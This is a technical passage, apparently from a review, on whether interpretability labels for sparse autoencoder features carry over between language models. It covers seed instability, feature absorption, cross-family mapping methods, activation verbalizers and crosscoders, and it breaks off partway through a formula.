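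BLAST's E-value corrects for the size of a database. Gröger and colleagues made a similar correction. They repeatedly shuffled the items in one model so that captions no longer lined up with their images, and each time they recomputed the scores and chose the best layer pair again. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data could produce. The convergence in global measures then largely disappeared. The models' sets of nearest neighbours still overlapped significantly, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. Gröger and colleagues propose the narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

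Later papers disagree about what the neighbour overlap means. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank possible standards of agreement from weak to strong. They place neighbour overlap near the weak end, whereas the original hypothesis claims agreement at the strongest level. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against explaining the results simply as local agreement without global agreement, because the measures also differ in what they compare. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share some structure but argues that there is no good reason to think they are converging on an underlying truth.

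Two papers from November 2026 are more favourable. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that measurements based on single captions underestimate the alignment, because a caption leaves out much of what is in an image. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the original trend still holds for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that vision and language models remain much less aligned with each other than models of the same kind, which is encouraging for comparisons between two language models.

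However, all these measures compare the positions of whole texts or images, not individual features. Two models could both place a lease next to other leases and still divide legal language into quite different features.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, come closest to connecting the hypothesis with features. They propose that a model represents an item X as

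f(X) = A (Z ∘ M) + noise

where Z is a list of zeros and ones for the attributes that X has, M gives the strength of each attribute, ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A holds the directions. A and M differ from model to model, but Z depends only on X. If that is how models work, a label that describes an entry in Z would be true of every model that represents the attribute.

Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on a variety of models and found that the SAE features were often better aligned across models than the raw activations. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about frequent words, with noise that appears to grow with the inverse square root of frequency. A word that is 100 times rarer would then have ten times as much noise, so labels for rare topics would be the hardest to copy. But a higher overall alignment score doesn't show that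 a particular feature in one model corresponds to any single feature in another.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

A simpler way to test whether SAEs find a fixed set of features is to train two of them on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same texts in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

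SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs on the Pythia model reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose call the unmatched features orphans. Many orphans have good labels, so the failure to match isn't just a matter of meaningless features. These are some of the pairs that their one-to-one matching produced, with the accuracy score of each label in brackets:

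| Cosine | Label in the first SAE | Label of its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language (0.91) | Punctuation marks or short words that connect clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places or institutions, usually in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols (0.95) | Percent symbols (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |

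The copied labels would have been right for the last two pairs and wrong for the first two, even though the source and target were the same model. Requiring a minimum cosine similarity would have prevented both errors.

The share of matching features depends on the SAEs' training setup. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more overlap with longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalises the total size of the activations instead of keeping only the K largest, also gave more consistent features. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not list the features that the model "truly" uses.

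Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and partly because the models and SAEs differed. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

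Removing stable features damaged both the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The two groups also had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features but only 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable features' labels and 32% of the stable features' labels. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the text of their labels alone.

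A feature may vanish when only the seed changes because different sets of features can describe the same activations equally well, just as two people can draw different axes on a flat surface and describe the same points. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different SAEs lie in much the same region of the activation space, and that this region has fewer dimensions than the one the stable features occupy. They showed that this can happen using artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team acknowledges that this explanation may not cover every unstable feature in a real model.

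They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but their labels could still get high scores. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature will be found again, even in the same model.

### Splitting and absorption

Two SAEs can also differ because one has a general feature where the other has several specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and it is common when researchers increase the size of the dictionary. In absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover, because a specific feature activates instead. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with "L" alongside a feature for "lion". The first may then not activate on "lion".

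Absorption lets an SAE use one feature instead of two. For example, if the direction for "lion" already includes the part that stands for an initial "L", the SAE can represent "lion" without also using the "L" feature. Training favours reconstructions that use few features, so it favours absorption.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured both effects in SAEs for an embedding model from Google, a type of model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. An SAE with 512 features had one for words beginning with "a". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the closest feature missed most of the words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as", and each of these groups had a feature of its own:

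| Share of words detected | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" feature, 512-feature SAE | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| "a" feature, 2,048-feature SAE | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Specific feature, 2,048-feature SAE | – | 87% | 89% | 78% |

If we copied the label "words beginning with a" from the small SAE to the large one, it would look right on many examples but be wrong about most words in three of these four groups. We could easily miss this when checking the label if our sample contained few of those words.

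Feature splitting resembles what happens when two copies of a duplicated gene divide the original function between them, which leaves the old annotation too broad for either copy. But unlike gene duplication, which happens in the organism itself, feature splitting can come entirely from the choice of dictionary size, with no difference between the models.

### Is there a fixed set underneath?

In still larger SAEs, the general "a" feature came back. Peng and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which each model does have a fixed set of features, which they call atoms. The theory starts from the assumption that

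f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the model's representation of a text x, the columns of A are the directions of M atoms, and z(x) says how strongly each atom is present. At most K atoms are active for any text.

Peng and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds and the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the set of atoms is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves space until the person needs to describe a tree on its own.

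Real SAEs are too small to include every atom. A second theorem covers this case, under further assumptions about the texts and how well the SAE has been trained. It guarantees that an SAE with m features will approximately recover atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common, and C is an unspecified constant. Making the SAE larger shrinks T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. Common atoms should therefore appear in any good SAE, but whether rare ones appear depends on its size and training data.

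To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the Google embedding model and a Llama-based one. About 70% of the features in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. They also trained SAEs on five different collections of text, and any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For directions found by principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was at most 15% and typically 1%. The general "a" feature stopped disappearing when they allowed the smaller SAEs to use more features at once, which suggests that some splitting results from the training settings and can be avoided.

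Peng and colleagues' 26 to 59% is not much higher than the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose took as evidence against a universal set, all at a minimum cosine of 0.7. But Peng and colleagues changed the training texts, which is a harsher test than changing the seed, and their theory predicts differences in the rarer features. The two papers disagree mainly about whether the unmatched features are real features that one SAE has missed, and less about the numbers.

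If rarity alone explained instability, frequent features would nearly always be stable, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least likely to be shared, but many of their orphans were active more often than features found in all nine SAEs. I find the atomic theory plausible for common features. For the rest, it seems at least as good an explanation that SAEs use different axes for the same region.

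The theory also does not yet cover different model families. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs for the same embedding model, but did not compare the Google model's features with those of the Llama-based model. The 26 to 59% range therefore does not measure how often different models share features. The first theorem implies that each model's atoms are unique, but it does not determine whether two models have the same atoms.

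### What disagreement between seeds means for matching

If the target model were an exact copy of the source model, a new SAE trained on it with a different seed would still miss some of the source features. About a quarter would have no counterpart with SAEs like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, and 58% would have none with Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs and stricter matching rule. Because the models would be identical, all of these missing matches would come from the SAEs.

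When a feature has no counterpart in a different model, either that model lacks the feature or its SAE happened not to include it. With only one SAE per model, researchers can't tell which. They can at least use the same method to report how well two SAEs for the same model match, as Ognev and colleagues did, and judge matches between families against that figure instead of a perfect score of 1.

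Training several SAEs for each model would show which features are stable, but it would cost several times as much, and saving money was one reason to copy labels. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single SAE. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the others and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then used a simple statistical classifier to predict each feature's stability from six measurements, such as how often and how strongly the feature is active.

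Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 61% for frequency alone. The best single measurement, at 82%, was how close a feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable, but crowded features reappeared more often. The matches also looked genuine, because matched features tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The team did not test whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output.

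These percentages leave out features that had a match in only one of the other SAEs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The method also depends on the SAEs having stable features. When each SAE could use 64 features at a time, 64% of the features were stable, but with 256 at a time only 3% were. Most of the features in those SAEs were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

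The classifier also worked on GPT-2 small, which belongs to another family, and ranked 77% of pairs correctly. It needed no stability data from GPT-2, but Lim and colleagues had to rescale the six measurements to GPT-2's typical values. Without rescaling, it ranked 41% correctly, worse than guessing. Someone with a large set of labels could use such a classifier to leave out the features least likely to have a counterpart in any other model. But Lim and colleagues did not check whether the features stable in Pythia also exist in GPT-2.

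## How accurate are labels copied by aligning two finished models?

Researchers have tried three ways of reusing one finished model's labels, or the system that writes them, on another model. Puri and colleagues search models from other families for counterparts of labelled Gemma features. Chen and colleagues transfer a whole SAE from a small model to a larger relative. Other groups train a language model to describe activations in words, then use it on a model it wasn't trained for. None of these groups copied a set of labels to a new model and counted how many were correct there, so we must infer the accuracy from other measurements.

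### From a labelled Gemma dictionary to other families

Puri and colleagues call their labelled dictionary a Concept Atlas. It is an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and a language model wrote its labels. The target models were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

They fitted a Procrustes map to the highest activations in each of 500,000 sentences. In their main tests, the target's components were individual neurons, so the map is a table T with a row for each neuron and a column for each atlas feature. Each row describes one neuron as a mixture of Gemma features.

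To look up a concept, a user writes a concept query q, which is a list with one entry per atlas feature. For chess, the entry for the feature labelled "Chess-related terminology and figures" is 1 and all the others are 0. The score of neuron k is the cosine between its row and the query:

sₖ = (Tₖ · q) / (‖Tₖ‖ × ‖q‖)

Suppose an atlas had only three features, for chess, cookery and law. A neuron with the row (0.8, 0, 0.6) would score 0.8 for chess, and one with the row (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Researchers can use the highest scores to choose which neurons to inspect. The list of every neuron's chess score is also a direction in the target model, so researchers can compare it with the activations on a text, or add it to the activations to push the model's output towards chess.

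In all three Llama versions, the chess query led to neurons that were active on chess texts, such as commentary on a game and a release note for a chess program. A query for "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences" gave looser matches. The example text for the base model's neuron was about dreams feeling real. For the chat version it was about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and for a version trained to reason it was about falling asleep on a plane. The label "dreams" seems right for the first neuron and doubtful for the other two, though one text per neuron isn't enough to decide.

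### Why one score is below 0.5 and the other is 0.97

Puri and colleagues tested the map in two ways. In the first test, they ranked new sentences by how well they matched each of 100 randomly chosen atlas features after translation. They also used this test to compare mapping methods.

The score is average precision. At each sentence in the ranking that activates the original Gemma feature, we calculate the share of sentences so far that activate it, then average these shares. If three sentences activate the feature, in positions 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. A random ranking would score about 0.046 here, the share of all sentences that activate the feature.

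Average precision ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Ministral, with the three Qwen models in between. Five layers of the chat version of Llama scored from 0.38 to 0.49, so the choice of layer mattered about as much as the choice of model. All the scores are at least seven times the chance level but well below a perfect 1. A sentence that activates the feature ranked above one that doesn't in 81 to 86% of pairs. However, sentences that don't activate the feature outnumber those that do by about 20 to 1, so many of them can still rank near the top.

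The scores are averages over the 100 features, so most features may have transferred moderately well, or some may have transferred almost perfectly and others not at all.

The second test, called semantic retrieval, started from neurons in layer 19 of the chat version of Llama:

1. Take a neuron that already has a label, which another group's automatic pipeline wrote for that neuron.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to write 20 texts that fit the label.
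3. Run the texts through Gemma and average the activations of the atlas features to get a concept query.
4. Translate the query into Llama and see how highly the original neuron ranks.

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each neuron's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Puri and colleagues report 0.97 for 454 neurons, compared with 0.015 expected by chance.

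One reason for the higher score is that the neurons were filtered. A neuron was kept only if its label had a high reliability score and it was the neuron that the generated texts activated most strongly in Llama itself. Neurons with vague or wrong labels would rarely have passed. The 100 atlas features in the first test were not filtered this way.

The second task also looks easier. Puri and colleagues report a chance-level mean reciprocal rank of 0.015, which is what a random ranking of 454 candidates gives. The correct neuron therefore seems to have competed with only 453 others, rather than with all of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer. Each query also drew on 20 texts and every atlas feature they activated, rather than on one feature as in the first test, so errors in translating single features could average out.

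Results for the other mapping methods confirm that the tests measure different abilities. One of them, a simplified version of Semantic Lens, describes each neuron by the atlas features active on the neuron's top texts. In this Llama layer, its average precision was 0.18, lower than the 0.23 for a table of correlations, but in the retrieval test it scored 0.80 and the correlations scored 0.25.

Neither test checked whether Gemma's labels were true of the target model. The first compared activations, so its result would be the same even if every label in the atlas were wrong. The second used the atlas only as a set of coordinates, and the labels it started from were Llama's own. So the 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of copied labels are right. Both scores are proxies for label accuracy. The first is more relevant to copying a single label, because it tests single features without preselecting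 the good ones.

### Steering with the atlas

Puri and colleagues' steering experiment comes closer to testing the labels. They assembled queries for ten concepts, such as gardening or video games, from groups of 4 to 34 atlas features, which they presumably chose by label. They added the translated direction to the target model's activations while it continued short prompts, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. If r is the share that did with steering and r₀ the share without, the score is

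100 × (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

which is 0 if steering has no effect and 100 if every continuation expresses the concept. Steering a single layer of Llama scored between 27 and 55, and steering five layers at once scored 85. Random directions in the same five layers scored 1.6. For GPT-2 and Qwen 3B, the scores were 24 and 25.

This is good evidence that broad topics carry over between families, but weaker evidence that individual labels are correct, since a query with 34 features can work even if several are mislabeled. The score also uses whichever steering strength worked best, and it doesn't measure the quality of the text. When the team steered Llama towards "Reddit comments" in a separate demonstration, the model kept repeating that it wasn't sure it understood the joke.

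Puri and colleagues also compared translated directions with directions computed in Llama from example texts about each concept. Averaged over five layers, the translated directions scored 32 and the native ones 38. Both sets came from example texts, so this comparison tests the map and not the labels.

### Carrying over the SAE itself

Chen and colleagues worked with pairs of models from the same family: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair they trained two maps at once, one in each direction. If x is an activation in the small model and y is the activation of the larger model on the same token, the maps are

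y ≈ U x + u

x ≈ V y + v

where U and V are matrices and u and v are constants. The loss penalises errors in both directions, and also any difference between an activation and the result of translating it to the other model and back.

To test the maps, they ran a text through the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and let the other model finish the prediction. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the loss on the next token was 3.08 (lower is better), about the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than for GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the loss was 3.28, worse than for either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The Gemma map evidently loses information that the larger model needs.

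With the two maps, an SAE for the small model can also be applied to the larger one. We translate y down, apply the SAE, and translate the result back up:

f = σ(E(V y + v) + b)

ŷ = U(D f + c) + u

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary SAE for the larger model, with encoder EV and decoder UD. Feature 4,693 keeps its number, so its label could be reused without extra work.

However, the carried SAE is much less accurate than the original. The table shows the share of activation variance that each SAE fails to explain, and how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

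| Model pair | Unexplained variance, original SAE | Unexplained variance, carried SAE | Rise in loss, original SAE | Rise in loss, carried SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Some of this loss is unavoidable because Pythia-70M has fewer dimensions than Pythia-160M. A carried SAE can't detect or reconstruct anything outside a 512-dimensional part of the larger space, and any features that only the larger model has may lie outside that part.

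Further training repairs the reconstruction and takes less compute than training a new SAE from scratch, but it moves the features away from the directions that the old labels described. These features moved less than features that started from random directions, which suggests that many started near useful directions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the old labels still fitted after this training.

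### Which features carry over?

To find out which kinds of feature survive the translation, Chen and colleagues divided them into structural and semantic features. They took a sentence and asked a language model for five versions with the same grammar but an unrelated meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature active in every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. Any other feature, such as one for food, counted as semantic. The division is rough, because a rewritten sentence often keeps a word like "But", and a feature for that word then counts as structural.

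For each feature, they multiplied its activation at a token by how strongly its direction favours the actual next word. They then correlated these products between the original feature and its carried copy. A high correlation means that the two are active in similar places and favour the same next words.

Structural features transferred fairly well and quite consistently. Semantic features varied more, with many of the best correlations and many of the worst. Labels such as "legal terms" describe semantic features, so an average score would be a poor guide to whether any one of them has transferred. Chen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that structural features are active more often, so preserving them does more to reduce the total error, which the map is fitted to minimise.

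The correlation doesn't involve the labels, and it mostly captures a feature's direct effect on the next word. Chen and colleagues also examined a GPT-2 feature that makes an attention head less active. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The copy carried into the larger model made one head less active and another more active, so a label that described only the first effect would be true but incomplete.

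### Probes and steering vectors

Two of Chen and colleagues' experiments had known correct answers. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's activations, on Pythia-70M and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. They used eight datasets in which the correct class of each text is known. Without retraining, probes based on SAE features did much better than probes based on random features on every dataset except those about programming code and human languages. Retraining the probes on Pythia-160M with the same transferred features brought their accuracy close to that of probes built on that model's own SAE.

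For the other experiment, they computed a direction that makes Gemma 2 answer in a particular language, translated it to the other size of the model, and counted how many of 163 answers were in that language. None of the prompts asked for it. These are some of the results:

| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
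| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The German direction transferred almost perfectly, but the Latvian one did not transfer at all, although Gemma 2 2B had working directions for both languages. Chen and colleagues found that languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. They fitted the maps on web text that is mostly English, so errors in the part of the space that matters for Latvian would have added little to the loss. If so, fitting the map on texts in more languages should help. In the 9B model, the translated French direction worked far better than the model's own, so a model's own direction is not always a good standard for judging a translated one.

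Steering towards other instructions, such as formatting requirements, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these steering directions on chat prompts, which contain special tokens that the maps were not trained on.

Both experiments measured real outcomes, so they are better evidence than a correlation. But the researchers defined each concept with labelled examples, whereas an SAE label is a guess about a feature that nobody defined in advance. That guess could be wrong even if the direction transfers perfectly. Every model pair Chen and colleagues tested also shared a family and a tokenizer. The next section covers Ognev and colleagues, who tested linear maps between families against a shared dictionary.

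### Describing another model's activations in words

Researchers can reuse the system that writes labels instead of copying existing ones. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe a model's activations in words. In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the natural language autoencoder, which trains a verbalizer together with a second model, the reconstructor, that has to recreate the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes ordinary English as replacing an SAE's learned dictionary. Each of these autoencoders is trained on a single layer of a single model.

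Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such an autoencoder still works after the model is fine-tuned. For each of four models, they used 20 copies fine-tuned to play Taboo by hiding a secret word. They measured how much of the variance in the activations remained after the autoencoder converted them into words and back, and compared this share with the original model's.

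| Model | Change on neutral prompts | Change on prompts about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

For three of the models, the autoencoder could be reused with little or no loss. The loss was larger for Llama and occurred mainly on prompts related to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had shifted Llama's activations the most, and the same amount of shift also caused a larger loss in Llama than in the other models. Heavier training made reuse even less successful, and the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens, most of them code.

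A good reconstruction shows that the description contains the information the reconstructor needs, but not that a person reading it would form a true belief about the activation. The secret words are a better test because the right answer is known. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned copy and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For seven copies of Qwen reserved for testing, the descriptions contained the secret word 9% of the time. After they trained the verbalizer on such differences from other copies, this rose to 36%, and the descriptions seldom named another copy's word. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 6% to 10%.

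These averages cover all prompt positions, and the verbalizer did much better at some than at others. A description can still omit the one fact an auditor is looking for.

### Verbalizers across model families

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a Qwen model to describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. Each of these models needs its own adapter, a small network that turns its activations into input that the Qwen model can use. The adapter first learns to help Qwen reconstruct the text that produced an activation. Qwen and the adapter then train together to answer questions about the text, such as what a person's profession was, without Qwen ever receiving the text itself.

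The scores measure how similar each answer was in meaning to a reference answer, with 1 being a perfect match. Qwen3-4B scored 0.37 when it answered questions about activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama scored 0.38 when trained the same way to answer questions about its own activations. The scores for two Gemma models and one Yi model were between 0.35 and 0.38. Crossing between families therefore lowered scores very little, although the answers were often far from the reference in either case.

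*Universal Activation Verbalizer* removed the adapter's output but kept the trained Qwen model, which then did much worse on questions about specific facts. This shows that the answers depended on the activations. But the test measures what someone can recover about the input text, not what a feature responds to. The paper did not test SAE features or their labels.

### Labels written from a feature's direction

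Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained verbalizers to label SAE features. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while it processes a prompt that ends in "The target concept is:", and the model completes the sentence. During training, they adjust the layers after that point until the completions match existing labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with automatically written labels. The finished verbalizer can label a new feature from its direction, without example texts.

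To use the verbalizer on another model's features, they train an adapter on ordinary text. It is a linear map plus a constant, A(x) = Wx + a, fitted by least squares to pairs of activations from the two models. A feature's direction d is a change in the activations, so they translate it by the change it causes in the adapter's output:

A(x + d) − A(x) = W d

The constant cancels out, and the verbalizer receives W d as if it were a direction in its own model.

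Meng and colleagues measured reference agreement, the share of features whose new label matched the Neuronpedia label in the judgment of another language model. They used three test sets for each SAE. The standard set has 1,000 features whose Neuronpedia labels passed a quality filter, and the strict set has 1,000 whose labels passed a tougher one. The third set has 200 features that passed the tougher filter and come early in the dictionary, where this type of SAE tends to put its most important features.

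| Source of the features | Verbalizer | Standard | Strict | Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B, with adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B, with adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |

For features from the 4B model, using the 27B verbalizer with an adapter lowered agreement by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with a verbalizer trained on the 4B model. For features from the 1B model, it raised agreement slightly, presumably because the 27B model is much better at writing labels. The adapter's results on the early features may be slightly too high, because Meng and colleagues used those features to choose which version of the adapter to keep.

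Crossing between models thus made the labels only modestly worse, but the models are all from the Gemma 3 family and share a tokenizer, so the experiment doesn't show how well an adapter would work between Gemma and Llama. Even with the adapter, about two thirds of the new labels for the 4B model's standard features, and over 80% of those for the 1B model's, disagreed with Neuronpedia's.

A new label can be right even when it disagrees with the reference. Meng and colleagues state that agreement is a proxy for accuracy, because the Neuronpedia labels used as references are themselves guesses. They inspected 200 random features from one SAE for the 27B model and found that 155 had no coherent pattern in their top texts. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. The filters removed many such cases from the test sets, which makes the references more trustworthy but means the results apply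 to the features easiest to label.

The measure is also lenient. The judge treats two labels as matching if they are synonyms, overlap strongly, or name closely associated concepts, or if one is a broader version of the other. An overly specific label, which would count as an overprediction in genomics, can therefore pass as a match.

A small forum experiment did transfer features between families, using a linear map to pass 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5-7B to a verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B. The resulting descriptions were usually recognisably related to those from Qwen's own verbalizer. But a feature for food preparation was described as one for preparing mushrooms, and Meng and colleagues' judge would probably have accepted that description.

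## Does training one dictionary for several models work better?

Matching two finished dictionaries can introduce mistakes, because each dictionary divides up its model's activations in its own way. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models at once, so that feature 4,693 in one model is also feature 4,693 in the others and nobody has to match them afterwards. One label then covers every model, provided the feature responds to the same thing in each.

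### Crosscoders and features that only look new

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and reconstructs several sets of activations together. They applied it to the layers of a single model and then to pairs of models. If x₁ and x₂ are two models' activations on the same text, the crosscoder is

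f = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

The models share one list of feature activations, f, but each model has its own decoder. A feature therefore has one direction in each model, and these directions can be quite different.

Researchers have mainly used crosscoders to find out what fine-tuning changes. If a feature's direction has a length of zero in the base model and a substantial length in the chat model, the feature appears to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this appearance is often false. The original training loss includes a penalty for each active feature,

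f × (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

where ‖d₁‖ and ‖d₂‖ are the lengths of its two directions. This penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model in two ways.

Suppose a feature matters a lot in the chat model and a little in the base model. A short base direction would slightly improve the reconstruction, but it would also increase the penalty. If the added penalty outweighs the improvement, training shrinks the base direction to zero, even though the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

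The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two features for one shared property. With an activation of 1 and directions of length 1, the penalty for a single shared feature is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The total penalty for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts is 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

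To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best reconstructs the base model's activations, then divide it by the best multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked chat-only, and most of them failed the test.

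A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts and does not penalize length, so using two features where one would do takes a place that another feature could fill. Minder and colleagues tested the result by adding the apparently chat-specific features to the base model's activations and running the chat model's later layers on them. The half that looked most chat-specific reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50% over the first few tokens of a response, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the original penalty, the lengths did not identify the useful features.

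Someone relying on the original version would therefore write new labels for many features that the base model already had. Even the improved version can't distinguish a feature that chat-tuning created from an old one that has become active on different texts, and in the second case the old label may be partly right. Features that really are exclusive to one model can be hard to label at all. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many texts and to respond to several unrelated things.

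### Letting each model work alone

A crosscoder's encoder needs activations from every model, so you have to run all the models to read one. Two later designs, both first built for image or multimodal models, give each model its own encoder. In the universal SAE (Thasarathan et al., 2025), a randomly chosen model's encoder encodes each batch, and every model's activations are reconstructed from that code. In SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi et al., 2026), all the models' encoders encode the text, and the features with the highest combined activation are kept for every model.

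SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, builds on both. They trained it on four base models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time, and the training data came from 3.9 million aligned positions in English web text.

The models choose the active features by a vote. If aₘ is the list of feature activations that model m's encoder produces, the procedure selects the 128 features with the highest totals in

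Σ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

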